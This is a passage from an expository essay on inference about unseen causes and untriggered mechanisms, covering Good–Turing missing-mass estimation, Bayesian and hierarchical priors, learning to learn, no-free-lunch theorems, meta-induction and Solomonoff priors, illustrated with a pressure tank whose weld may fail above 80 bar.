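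Mossel and Ohannessian turn this into a proof with a coupling, a way of drawing two samples together so that each still follows its own distribution. With their coupling, A and B produce an identical record of this kind with probability at least 2 in 10,000. A method that was almost always accurate for both distributions would have to be accurate for both on some of these identical records, which is impossible.

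The same argument applies at every later step. At each, Mossel and Ohannessian choose the division that makes the given method fail, and together these choices define a single distribution. As the sample grows, the causes in question become rarer, but the factor stays at 7/5 and the probability of an identical record never falls below 2 in 10,000. The result holds even if the statistician knows the distribution was built this way.

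This result shows that estimates of the missing mass can fail to converge, not that they are wrong by many orders of magnitude. The two values in the proof differ by only 40%, and the theorem as proved guarantees only a relative error above 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%. Mossel and Ohannessian say that they did not seriously try to improve these figures. The theorem gives no reason to think that the company's 1.2% could just as easily be one in a billion.

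The result extends to continuous measurements, where the unknown is the probability that the next observation will exceed every earlier one. If the pressure in the tank varied from one filling to the next, this would be the chance of a record pressure at the next filling. Again, no method can estimate this probability with small relative error for every distribution. Statisticians who estimate extremes therefore assume that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape. Under that assumption, the engineer could estimate how often a surge would reach 80 bar, but she still wouldn't know whether the weld would hold at that pressure.

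### Why heavy tails help

The relative error of the Good–Turing estimate approaches zero as the sample grows if the distribution has a heavy tail, with many rare causes whose probabilities fall off slowly. Ohannessian and Dahleh proved this in 2012 for distributions that roughly follow a power law, such as one in which the tenth most common cause is a hundredth as probable as the most common, and the hundredth is a ten-thousandth as probable.

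The difference comes from the number of causes seen exactly once. If the probabilities fall by half from each cause to the next, the expected number of such causes stays near 1.4, however long the record becomes. The Good–Turing estimate then keeps jumping between values such as 0, 1/n and 2/n. With a heavy tail, the number of causes seen once keeps growing, so random fluctuations matter less. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a later theorem showing that this growth is enough for the relative error to vanish.

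Convergence can still be slow. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) show in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* that for power laws the relative error shrinks like n to the power −α/2, where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger for heavier tails. In the example above α is 1/2, so the company would need 16 times as many incidents to halve the error. They also prove that no other method converges faster on all such distributions.

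Incidents often have several causes at once, and the same pattern holds for them. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) covers samples in which each observation can have several features. No estimator converges in relative error without assumptions about how common the features are, but a version of the Good–Turing estimate does when the feature frequencies are heavy-tailed.

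Estimation of the missing mass fails when the tail is light and the probabilities of rare causes can vary freely. If a statistician knows that the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each cause to the next, she can estimate the factor from the common causes and calculate the missing mass from it, even though the tail is light. Mossel and Ohannessian's paper includes this case, which is an important exception to their statement that for estimating the probabilities of rare events "heavy tails are both necessary and sufficient".

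In either case, the statistician must assume something about causes she has not seen. Ayed and colleagues defend the assumption of heavy tails by pointing out that power laws appear in data from many fields. That is a good reason to expect one in a new dataset, but the dataset cannot confirm it, because the definition of a heavy tail concerns what happens in the limit. The probabilities of the company's causes could follow a power law for the first 10,000 causes and then drop sharply, and a record with 50 causes would look almost the same as if the power law had continued.

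### A prior for causes no one has thought of

A Bayesian faces a more basic difficulty, because she seems to need a prior for each possible cause before seeing the data. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, calls this the problem of unanticipated knowledge and distinguishes it from observing something to which one had given a probability of zero. A traveller who comes across a giant panda in a new country may find such an animal plausible afterwards, but she had never considered it, so she seems to have no earlier belief to update.

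Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838. If t kinds were known at the start and there have since been N observations, he gives the next observation a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) of belonging to a new kind. De Morgan did not explain clearly why this should be right, but Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known kind. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, or of a colour that has not appeared before if the drawn ball was black.

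The urn contains N + t + 1 balls after N draws, one of which is black. We can make new kinds more or less common by giving the black ball a weight θ instead of 1. If no kinds were known at the start, the probability of a new one is then θ/(N + θ).

Zabell justifies the rule by drawing on the work of J. F. C. Kingman and assigning prior probabilities to the ways the incidents could be grouped by cause. The company cannot list the causes before the incidents occur, but it can consider patterns such as "the first and seventh incidents will share a cause, and the third will have one of its own". Each such pattern is a partition of the incidents into groups. Zabell assumes that two partitions are equally probable if they have the same number of groups of each size, which is a form of exchangeability that does not require names for the kinds. A standard prior over partitions then leads to De Morgan's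 rule.

On this account, we can have opinions about how common the most common kind will be, or the second most common, without knowing what either is. This partly solves the problem of the catch-all hypothesis, because a Bayesian can give a definite probability to "some cause not on my list" and update it as incidents accumulate. She still cannot say what that cause would do.

The corresponding prior over distributions is called a Dirichlet process, and θ is its concentration. After 1,000 incidents, a concentration of 1 gives a probability of about 0.1% for a new cause, while a concentration of 10 gives about 1%. Once the concentration is fixed, the 12 causes seen once make no difference to this answer. A different prior, the stable process, produces power laws with the parameter α introduced above. Its estimate is α times the number of different causes, divided by the number of incidents.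 For the company's record, the answers are:

| Method | Probability that the next incident has a new cause |
|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 1.2% |
| Dirichlet process, concentration 1 | 0.1% |
| Dirichlet process, concentration 10 | 1.0% |
| Stable process, α = 0.24 | 1.2% |
| Stable process, α = 0.5 | 2.5% |

The record can help us choose between these settings. With a concentration of 1, we would expect only about 7 different causes in 1,000 incidents, and with a concentration of 10, about 47. Since the company found 50, a statistician unsure of the concentration would soon abandon the value of 1. A concentration of 12 would produce about 12 causes seen once, as in the record, and gives an estimate of 1.2%. The stable process also gives 1.2% if we choose α to match the share of causes seen once. The prior matters less here than it did for the weld, where no record could favour 1% over 20%.

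Even with the right prior, the relative uncertainty about the missing mass never goes away, and Ayed and colleagues use this to prove the impossibility theorem more simply. Suppose a distribution is drawn from a Dirichlet process with a concentration of 1. After 1,000 incidents, the missing mass has an expected value of 0.1% and a 90% probability of lying between 0.005% and 0.3%. After a million incidents, both ends of that range are about a thousand times smaller, so their ratio is still about 60. Whatever estimate a statistician gives, there is more than a 75% chance that the true value differs from it by over 10% of the estimate. Therefore no method can converge for distributions drawn from this prior, which means that no method can converge for every distribution.

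The uncertainty in this proof is much wider than the factor of 7/5, but still limited. Under the same prior, the missing mass has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being less than a thousandth of its expected value.

Tails matter here too, because distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process have light tails. Mossel and Ohannessian note that this prior worked poorly in models of language, where there are very many rare words. Researchers later adopted a related prior with heavy tails, which gives results very similar to those of the Good–Turing estimate.

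### From a new cause to a catastrophe

The 1.2% covers all new causes together, so the company cannot use it to decide which part of a plant to inspect. Most of these causes may be new only to the company's own records, and a metallurgist might recognise half of them.

The figure also depends on how investigators classify incidents. If they recorded only "equipment" or "human error", no cause would appear just once and the estimate would be zero. If they recorded every detail, each incident would be the only one of its kind and the estimate would be 100%. Each figure could be accurate for its own classification, so an estimate of the missing mass means little until someone decides what counts as a new cause.

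The total also doesn't indicate how severe a new cause would be. Feldman and colleagues show that the Good–Turing estimate can be restricted to a set of kinds that the analyst fixes in advance. If the company defined "severe" before looking at the record, and one of the 12 causes seen once was severe, the estimate for a new severe cause would be 0.1%. The guarantee again covers only additive error, so it is little help if severe causes are very rare.

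The estimate can also fail if the analyst uses the same record to choose the set. An analyst who defined "severe" after seeing the record, to exclude all 12 causes, would get an estimate of zero, whatever the true risk. Feldman and colleagues prove that the estimate remains accurate if the choice depends only weakly on the record, or if the analyst chooses from a sufficiently simple class of sets.

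Estimates for the distant future are less reliable than estimates for the next incident. Good and Toulmin devised a formula to estimate the number of new kinds in a further sample. If the further sample is t times as large as the original, the formula takes t times the number of kinds seen once, subtracts t² times the number seen twice, adds t³ times the number seen three times, and so on. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes, the formula performs well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond that. Suppose 4 of the company's causes appeared three times and 3 appeared four times. The first four terms then add up to 7 new causes for another 1,000 incidents, but to −153 for another 3,000.

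Incidents may also not be independent. Chang and colleagues randomly split Ariana Grande's tweets into two parts, did the same with Jimmy Fallon's, and used one part to predict the share of new words in the other. There were more new words than the confidence intervals allowed. One explanation they suggest is that people and topics become popular briefly and appear in only one tweet. Industrial incidents can cluster similarly. If one faulty batch of valves causes five incidents in a week, that cause is never counted among those seen only once, and the estimate will be too low.

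The most important limit for untriggered mechanisms is that the estimate applies only to the source of the record. In *NOVA* (2026), which concerns knowledge discovery by AI systems, the Good–Turing estimate covers only what the current generator would produce next. Similarly, the company's estimate covers only the next incident under present operating conditions. If no filling ever goes above 60 bar, the flaw in the weld has no chance of causing that incident, so it contributes nothing to the missing mass. The 1.2% estimate could be exactly right, and the tank could still burst on the first day the factory ran it at 90 bar.

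The company could try to allow for such changes by treating whole plants, instead of single incidents, as the draws. It would then have to assume that the next plant comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

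## Learning a prior from many environments, and the objection to it

The main reply to the proofs of underdetermination is that we can learn a prior for an untriggered mechanism from earlier systems instead of inventing one. If the engineer can treat whole tanks as draws from one source, she can use other tanks to estimate how likely such a mechanism is in hers, which she cannot do from her own tank's record alone.

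### A prior for the prior

Suppose the firm that made her tank built 40 others to the same design, and inspectors later pressurized all 40 above 80 bar. Six had the suspected flaw and burst.

Hierarchical Bayes handles such cases with probabilities at two levels. At the lower level, each tank either has the flaw or does not. The upper level concerns π, the unknown share of the firm's tanks that have it. The engineer starts with a hyper-prior, a probability distribution over π, and updates it on the 40 tests. The mean of the updated distribution becomes her prior for her own tank.

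If the hyper-prior is uniform, Laplace's rule of succession gives this average as (6 + 1)/(40 + 2) = 7/42, or about 17%. The rule applies at 90 bar here because the cases are tanks that the inspectors tested at that pressure, whereas the earlier cases were fillings at 60 bar. The proportion itself is still uncertain, with a 95% probability of being between about 7% and 29%.

Different hyper-priors give different answers, but the answers converge as tests accumulate. In this table, one engineer starts as if she had already seen 1 flawed tank in 100, and her colleague starts as if he had seen 1 in 5.

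| Hyper-prior | Before any tests | After 6 bursts in 40 tanks | After 600 bursts in 4,000 tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if 1 flawed in 100 | 1% | 5% | 14.7% |
| As if 1 flawed in 5 | 20% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| Uniform | 50% | 16.7% | 15.0% |

Tests of other tanks can bring the engineer and her colleague closer to agreement, which no number of fillings at 60 bar could have done. But someone who is certain that π is exactly 1% will stay at 1% whatever the tests show.

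Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, works out how much a learner gains in this way. In his model, each task has *a* parameters of its own and shares *b* others with every task from the same source. The shared parameters determine the prior, and the learner does not know them at the start. Baxter measures loss as the extra information the learner needs to encode each new observation, compared with someone who knows the task's true distribution. With *n* tasks and a large number *m* of examples of each, the total loss per task is approximately:

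(a + b/n) × (log m)/2

A learner who knew the true prior would have a loss of *a* × (log *m*)/2. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 100, the factor multiplying (log *m*)/2 is 105 for a single task, 6 for 100 tasks and 5 for the learner who already knows the prior. With enough tasks, not knowing the prior adds almost nothing to the loss. The result assumes that the true prior is among those the learner considers (realizability).

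### Learning which hypotheses to consider

A learner can also acquire an inductive bias without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes a learner that chooses a hypothesis space by trying candidate spaces on many tasks. A task is a distribution over input-output pairs, such as images of characters labelled "A" or "not A". An environment has a task distribution Q, which determines how often each task comes up.

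The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces. A good space contains a good hypothesis for most tasks in the environment, so Baxter defines a space's loss by taking the loss of its best hypothesis for each task and averaging over tasks drawn from Q. The learner cannot calculate this average because Q is unknown. Instead, it draws *n* tasks and takes *m* examples of each. For each space, it finds the hypothesis that best fits each task's examples and averages the training losses across tasks. It then chooses the space with the lowest average.

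Baxter proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss of every space in the family exceeds its training loss by at most ε, provided that:

n ≥ (256/ε²) × ln(8C₁/δ)

m ≥ (256/nε²) × ln(8C₂/δ), and m ≥ 64/ε²

Losses run from 0 to 1. C₁ is the number of representatives needed to approximate every space in the family to within ε/32, and C₂ is the corresponding number for sets of *n* hypotheses, one per task, all from the same space.

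For a family of 1,000 spaces, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first formula requires about 307,000 tasks. Much of this comes from loose constants. If the learner knew the best loss on each training task exactly, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, would reduce the number to about 500.

The guarantee is about average loss across tasks, so a space can meet it and still fail badly on a few of them. Baxter limits how many. For example, if a space's average loss is at most 2%, at most 4% of tasks can have a loss of 50% or more. That limit helps little if the failures are the catastrophes. If 1 tank in 100 has the flaw, a space containing only the rule "this tank never bursts" has an average loss of at most 1% but is wrong about every flawed tank.

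A space that also contains the rule "this tank bursts at 80 bar and above" has no loss. But the engineer must then choose between the two rules, and both fit her fillings at 60 bar. Baxter's guarantee for learning a new task again applies only to fresh draws, so it does not cover 80 bar. The engineer can therefore learn from such a space that the flaw deserves consideration, but she still needs a hierarchical prior to say how probable it is.

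### Features that many tasks share

Baxter's main application is to neural networks that learn a set of features, which are useful summaries of the input. Every task uses the same features but combines them with its own weights. Let *k* be the number of features and W the number of adjustable weights that compute them. Up to constant factors, the theorem then requires:

n ≥ (1/ε²) × [W ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

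m ≥ (1/ε²) × [(k + 1 + W/n) ln(1/ε) + (1/n) ln(1/δ)]

The important term is W/n, because the examples needed to learn the features are spread over all the tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, k + 1 + W/n is 10,011 for one task, 111 for 100 tasks and 12 for 10,000 tasks. Once the features are learned, the number of examples needed for a new task grows only with k, but the number of training tasks has to grow in proportion to W.

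The method can work on real data. Baxter reports that he and Bartlett trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 other characters. The new characters, however, belonged to the same writing system.

The learner still depends on the family of spaces it is given, which Baxter calls its hyper-bias. If the family contains only small sets of features and no small set suits the environment, every choice will be poor. If it contains only the space of all possible functions, the learner has nothing to choose between. Baxter accepts that guesswork remains but argues that a hyper-bias can be much weaker than a bias, because it is easier to assume that some useful set of features exists than to say what the features are.

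### What several environments reveal about causes

Data from many environments can also reveal causal structure that data from a single environment cannot determine. The starting point is the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem about infinite sequences of yes-or-no cases. If the cases are exchangeable, their joint probability is the same as if someone had first drawn an unknown proportion θ and then drawn each case independently, with probability θ of a yes. So an engineer who regards tanks as exchangeable, in a sequence that could continue indefinitely, already reasons as if there were an unknown proportion π with a hyper-prior.

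Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extend the theorem to pairs of variables, X and Y. They add the condition that once we know the X values of some cases, the X value of a further case carries no more information about their Y values. In their example, X is a patient's symptom and Y a doctor's diagnosis. If we know a patient's own symptom, another patient's symptom does not help us predict her diagnosis. Under these conditions the joint probability of N pairs is:

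P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ψ) p(xᵢ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ controls how X arises and ψ controls how Y responds to X. The product runs over all N pairs, and the integrals average over θ and ψ using the distributions μ and ν. Because μ and ν are separate, the two mechanisms are statistically independent. Guo and colleagues present this as the first statistical formalization of the principle of independent mechanisms.

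An example shows why several environments help. Suppose Y copies X with an error rate of 10%. In the first environment, X is a fair coin, so the probability that Y is 1 given that X is 1 is 90%, and so is the probability that X is 1 given that Y is 1. These data fit either causal direction. In the second environment, X is 1 in 80% of cases. The probability that Y is 1 given that X is 1 is still 90%, but the probability that X is 1 given that Y is 1 is now 97%. If Y were the cause, both the frequency of Y and the way X depends on Y would have had to change between the environments by matching amounts, which would be a strange coincidence if the two mechanisms were independent.

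Guo and colleagues prove that, assuming faithfulness, a researcher with data from enough environments can recover the whole causal graph, the diagram of which variables directly cause which. This overcomes one limit of observational data from a single source, but others remain. With two variables, for example, their method cannot distinguish among models that contain hidden common causes.

The theorem also does not cover a mechanism that has never been triggered. If 40 factories run their tanks at different pressures but never above 60 bar, their records may establish that pressure causes strain, but they contain nothing about bursting at 80 bar. All the environments, including the one where we apply the result, must also share one causal graph. The assumption that mechanisms are independent can also fail. If operators run weaker tanks at lower pressures, how they set the pressure carries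 information about how the tank responds to it.

### The counting proof one level up

The objection to all these methods is that learning from past tasks is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this even for a learner that has discovered the complete function behind every past problem.

Suppose a learner faces a sequence of *N* problems, each with a function that assigns one of *k* outputs to each of *n* inputs. There are kⁿ possible functions. After the learner has seen *m* problems, k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ complete sequences are still possible. Any particular function comes next in k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of them, which is the same fraction, 1/kⁿ, for every function. The proof numbers the possible functions, which turns the sequence of problems into a single function from each problem's position to the number of its function. The counting argument for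 a single task then applies.

Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the argument to evolution, which might seem to have learned its biases without a prior. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive one number as input, and only those that output the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three. But if the original population contained all functions equally, only 1 in 19 survivors will pass a fourth test on a number not yet tested. Selection here works exactly like Bayesian updating, with the original population as the prior. They suggest that in reality simple functions were more common from the start, because molecules readily form simple computing machines.

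A uniform prior over histories gives a probability of 1/2 for the 41st tank. It also gave 1/2 for the next filling, where the uniform hyper-prior gave 1/6.

However, that prior treats each tank as a fair coin toss and rules out every proportion of flawed tanks other than 50%. If the proportion were 50%, the chance of finding six or fewer flawed tanks among 40 would be about 4 in a million. Someone who accepts that the tanks share one source and gave other proportions any reasonable prior will quickly abandon 50%. A person could keep 50% for the 41st tank only if she had ruled out other proportions in advance or doubted that it came from the same source as the first 40.

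Baxter's theorem is consistent with the counting proof for the same reason. The theorem holds for every task distribution, including one in which all functions are equally probable. In that environment no restricted space would do well, and the learner would learn this from its high training losses. If some space does well on enough training tasks, it will very probably do well on average on new tasks from the same distribution. The counting proof does not assume that new tasks come from the same distribution, because it gives equal weight to a sequence whose pattern ends at the next task and one whose pattern continues.

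### Wolpert and Schurz on meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify learning from past success without any such premise. He proposes meta-induction, which means scoring each available method of prediction and relying on those that have done best so far. If two methods alternate in being right, each is right half the time, but someone who always follows the current leader can be wrong every time. Schurz therefore favours a weighted average of the methods' predictions.

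The guarantee holds for any sequence of events. In a standard version with K methods, T rounds and a loss between 0 and 1 per round, the total loss of the weighted average exceeds that of the best method by at most √(T ln K / 2). With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 107, or roughly 1 per 100 rounds. The excess is called regret, and it becomes negligible per round as T grows.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) applies his averages over all functions and all priors to meta-induction and concludes that it does no better than any other method. His example uses cross-validation to choose between two rules, one that always predicts the more common outcome so far and one that always predicts the less common. The rules always disagree, so cross-validation always disagrees with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the rule that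 cross-validation rejects. Whenever one method does better than chance, the other does worse, and there are priors that favour each.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics of regret. Two methods can have the same average performance even though one wins by a large margin in a few worlds and the other by a small margin in many. He calls such differences "head-to-head" distinctions, but argues that conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to choose a method because of them. He adds that scientists usually compare only a few theories and revise them rarely, so guarantees about constant revision offer little support for what they do.

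Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging over all priors is just a uniform prior at a second level. He illustrates this by showing that if an event's probability is uniformly distributed, its expected value is 1/2. The example works only for a single event. When events repeat, the same uniform distribution leads to Laplace's rule, under which past outcomes change the probability of the next one. But Schurz's conclusion is correct for a uniform average over all distributions on whole sequences, because by symmetry that average makes every sequence equally probable.

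Schurz also points out that a uniform prior over infinite sequences assigns zero total probability to the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are uncountably many such worlds, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed, so he thinks we should not exclude them in advance. As for anti-cross-validation, his guarantee covers only accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions the meta-inductivist can observe. Once she can observe the predictions of anti-cross-validation, her success rate approaches that method's wherever it is the best one.

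The restriction to accessible methods matters when new methods become available. Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that allows for a growing pool of methods.

Even if Schurz is right, meta-induction cannot help the engineer much. Two methods that disagree only about pressures above 80 bar have identical scores after 10,000 fillings at 60 bar. The guarantee also concerns total loss over a long run, and missing a burst adds at most 1 point, so a method could miss the only burst in 10,000 rounds and still be well within the permitted regret of 107.

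### When the next environment comes from the same source

Sometimes we can make the premise true. If inspectors have 41 tanks and choose by lot which 40 to test, the random choice makes the remaining tank exchangeable with the others, no matter how many of the tanks are flawed, and the inspectors don't need a theory of steel to establish this.

But nobody chooses the next plant or technology at random. Companies often build a new plant because it differs from the old ones, for example by running at a higher pressure. We then have to judge which differences matter, and a formal test of similarity would rest on assumptions of its own. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise argues that any procedure for deciding whether a model's frame is adequate is itself a frame, so it "inherits the original problem one level up". In 2020, Wolpert considered a similar plan, recording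 how algorithms perform on real problems and training another algorithm to predict which will do best. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to that algorithm too.

This regress always leaves some assumption in place, but some assumptions are less doubtful than others. After 4,000 tests of similar tanks, an engineer who still says 1% for the next one needs a specific reason to think it is different. Baxter is right that a weak assumption combined with many tasks can replace a strong one. The objection is much more serious when the next environment may contain a kind of mechanism that none of the earlier ones had, because the premise then assumes most of what we wanted to know.

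### Counting types instead of worlds

A computer can simulate a million worlds to use as additional tasks, but the number of worlds is the wrong sample size if the question concerns a new type of mechanism.

Suppose a researcher programs 20 types of mechanism and generates 50,000 worlds from each. In three of the types, every world has a hidden hazard, and in the other 17 none does. So 150,000 of the million worlds have a hazard. If the next world comes from the same mix of 20 types, the probability that it has a hazard is 15%, with a sampling error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

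The million worlds provide only 20 cases for predicting a world built from a 21st type, and three of those cases are hazardous. If we treat the types as exchangeable and use a uniform hyper-prior, the probability of a hazard is (3 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 18%. The share of hazardous types has a 95% probability of lying between about 5% and 36%. Another million worlds from the same 20 types would not change these figures.

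Usually the type will affect the risk without settling it completely. Let T be the number of types, drawn independently, with N worlds divided equally among them. If σ_B² is the variance of the hazard rate between types and σ_W² the average variance between worlds of the same type, the variance of the estimated average rate is:

σ_B²/T + σ_W²/N

Generating more worlds shrinks only the second term. If hazard rates differ between types with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 20 types has a standard error of about 2.2 points, however many worlds the researcher generates. The rate for one new type will typically differ from that average by about 10 points.

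The same applies to *n*, the number of tasks in Baxter's theorem, which counts independent draws from the task distribution. When the question is about new types, each type is one draw, so *n* is 20. That is far too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply to a network with 10,000 feature weights.

Even 20 may be too high. A researcher who picks types by hand is not sampling them at random from a distribution, and five smooth curves that differ only slightly in shape may count for little more than one. The number also depends on how she divides mechanisms into types, just as the missing mass depends on how investigators classify causes.

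Real environments can overlap in the same way. Suppose the 40 tested tanks were welded with rod from eight batches, five tanks to a batch, and the 41st with rod from a ninth. If the rod caused the flaw, six flawed tanks would mean at least two bad batches. If exactly two were bad, the engineer has eight cases instead of 40, and her probability that the ninth batch is bad is (2 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 30%. To get the probability that the 41st tank is flawed, she would still need to know how often a bad batch produces a flawed tank.

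## Priors that favour simple mechanisms

Any method that learns a prior from earlier tanks or tasks needs an assumption that cannot be learned from them. One proposal is to end this regress with a single fixed preference for hypotheses with short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this is the only known answer to their counting proof.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule or record x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x in a given programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

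Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if we draw a string at random, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter will print it is at most 2 to the power 1 − k. For 20 bits, this upper limit is about 2 in a million. The uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorems therefore puts almost all its weight on worlds with no pattern that a short program could capture.

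A preference for short programs also favours f₁ over f₂. Both functions fitted the same three points, but f₁(x) = x is shorter to write. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can easily write a predictor that settles on f₁ after the first point. A predictor that settles on f₂ before seeing all three points would need the equivalent of those points in its code.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior over everything a computer could print. Imagine someone who writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and a particular 11-bit program with half that probability. The prior probability of a record x is the total for all programs whose output begins with x. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula:

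P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next symbol is a, given the record x, is P(xa)/P(x). Programs that would have printed a different record get zero weight, and the others keep their relative weights, as Bayes' rule requires.

No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them. Defenders of the prior therefore treat it as an ideal and look for ways to approximate it.

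### The guarantee and its constant

Solomonoff's prior amounts to a weighted mixture of predictors, and a mixture always does nearly as well as each of its members. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the short proof. Suppose predictor i has weight wᵢ in the mixture. The mixture's probability for a record is a sum, and one term of that sum is wᵢ times the probability that predictor i gave the record. The mixture's probability is therefore at least as large as this term. If we measure loss in bits, as log₂ of 1 divided by the probability given to what happened, then for every record:

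loss of the mixture − loss of predictor i ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

If a predictor has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most 100 bits, however long the record is and wherever it came from. Over 10,000 predictions, this averages at most 0.01 bits each. If the predictor is always certain and always right, the mixture can give the true outcome a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each time adds at least one bit to its loss.

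The 100 bits are the additive constant in the guarantee. They do not grow with the record, but they depend on the programming language. Under the invariance theorem, changing the language alters K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every x and roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The choice of language therefore matters less per observation as the record grows.

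### Simplicity relative to what we already know

Any prior favours hypotheses that are simple in some language. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 can adopt a code that states it in about 10 bits and states more probable hypotheses in fewer. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure simplicity by how short a description is for someone who already has certain information, which they call her information vantage point, instead of looking for an absolute measure. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" describe the whole play to a reader who has a copy.

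Let q be a string containing all the information the learner can consult, and let P_q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q prints an output beginning with x. Let r be the code of a rival predictor and L the loss in bits. In slightly simplified notation, their regret theorem is:

L(P_q, x) − L(r, x) ≤ I_q(r : x) + c

I_q(r : x) = log₂ [ P_qr(x) / P_q(x) ]

P_qr gives programs access to both q and r, and c depends only on the reference computer. I_q(r : x) is the number of bits that access to r saves in describing the data x when q is already available.

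The proof takes two steps. A random program with access to r may run r, so P_r(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x. Adding access to q can lower P_r(x) by at most another fixed factor, since a program can ignore q. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

A rival can therefore beat P_q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks, such as next year's sporting results. A second theorem shows that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to produce a rival with much such information. The engineer therefore has to learn something new about the tank to do substantially better than P_q.

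Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than P_q, not that P_q will predict accurately. They also limit the theorem to logarithmic loss, under which a predictor can hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If the predictor must answer yes or no and is scored by its mistakes, Putnam's method again produces sequences on which it is always wrong. On any such sequence, either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider these sequences unnatural, but the limit to logarithmic loss still matters for the tank, because whether to run it at 90 bar is a yes-or-no decision.

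### Do real data favour short rules?

Whether a preference for short programs suits the world is partly an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with models from 2023 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced.

They first measured how far the labels in real datasets could be compressed. A model that assigns a probability to each label can be used to encode the labels, with more probable labels taking fewer bits. The total size is the model's logarithmic loss plus the bits needed to store the model and the decoding program. For two standard image collections and most of the tabular datasets they tried, this total was well below the size of a plain list of labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

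They then tested whether a network designed for one kind of data was also biased towards simplicity on other kinds. They turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no special relation. A bound based on how far each trained network could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

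Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated from small formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates it, roughly as under Solomonoff's prior. Even GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce repetitive strings.

Sterkenburg describes a similar pattern in a later experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave a network random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of estimated complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues cite projects that train networks on the output of random programs so that the networks learn to approximate Solomonoff's prior directly.

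Sterkenburg and Ebtekar's group both doubt that such results settle the matter. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the low complexity is relative to, and they note that their counting proof also applies to an argument from success on past datasets. Sterkenburg regards a match between a network's bias and one compression method as a starting point, since researchers still have to find out which kinds of data suit that bias.

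The experiments also concern patterns in collected data. A record of 10,000 safe fillings compresses equally well whether or not the weld has a flaw, so compressing such records well cannot show what prior probability to assign to the flaw.

### Thirty extra bits for a flaw

Suppose the rule "the tank holds at every pressure" has a certain description length, and the rule "the tank holds below 80 bar and bursts at 80 and above" takes 30 bits more. If these are the only two hypotheses and each gets half the weight for every extra bit, the odds on the flaw are 1 to 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Other differences in length give other priors:

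| Extra bits needed to state the flaw | Prior probability of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 6.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion |
| 50 | about 1 in a million billion |

The engineer's 1% and her colleague's 20% differ by less than 5 bits, while one character of ordinary program text usually takes 8.

Suppose a second programming language has a built-in instruction for thresholds, which shortens the description of the flaw by 20 bits relative to the other rule. The description now takes 10 extra bits, and the flaw's probability rises by a factor of about a million, to 0.1%. If a burst would cost $1 billion, the expected cost of running the tank at 80 bar is about $1 in the first language and about $1 million in the second.

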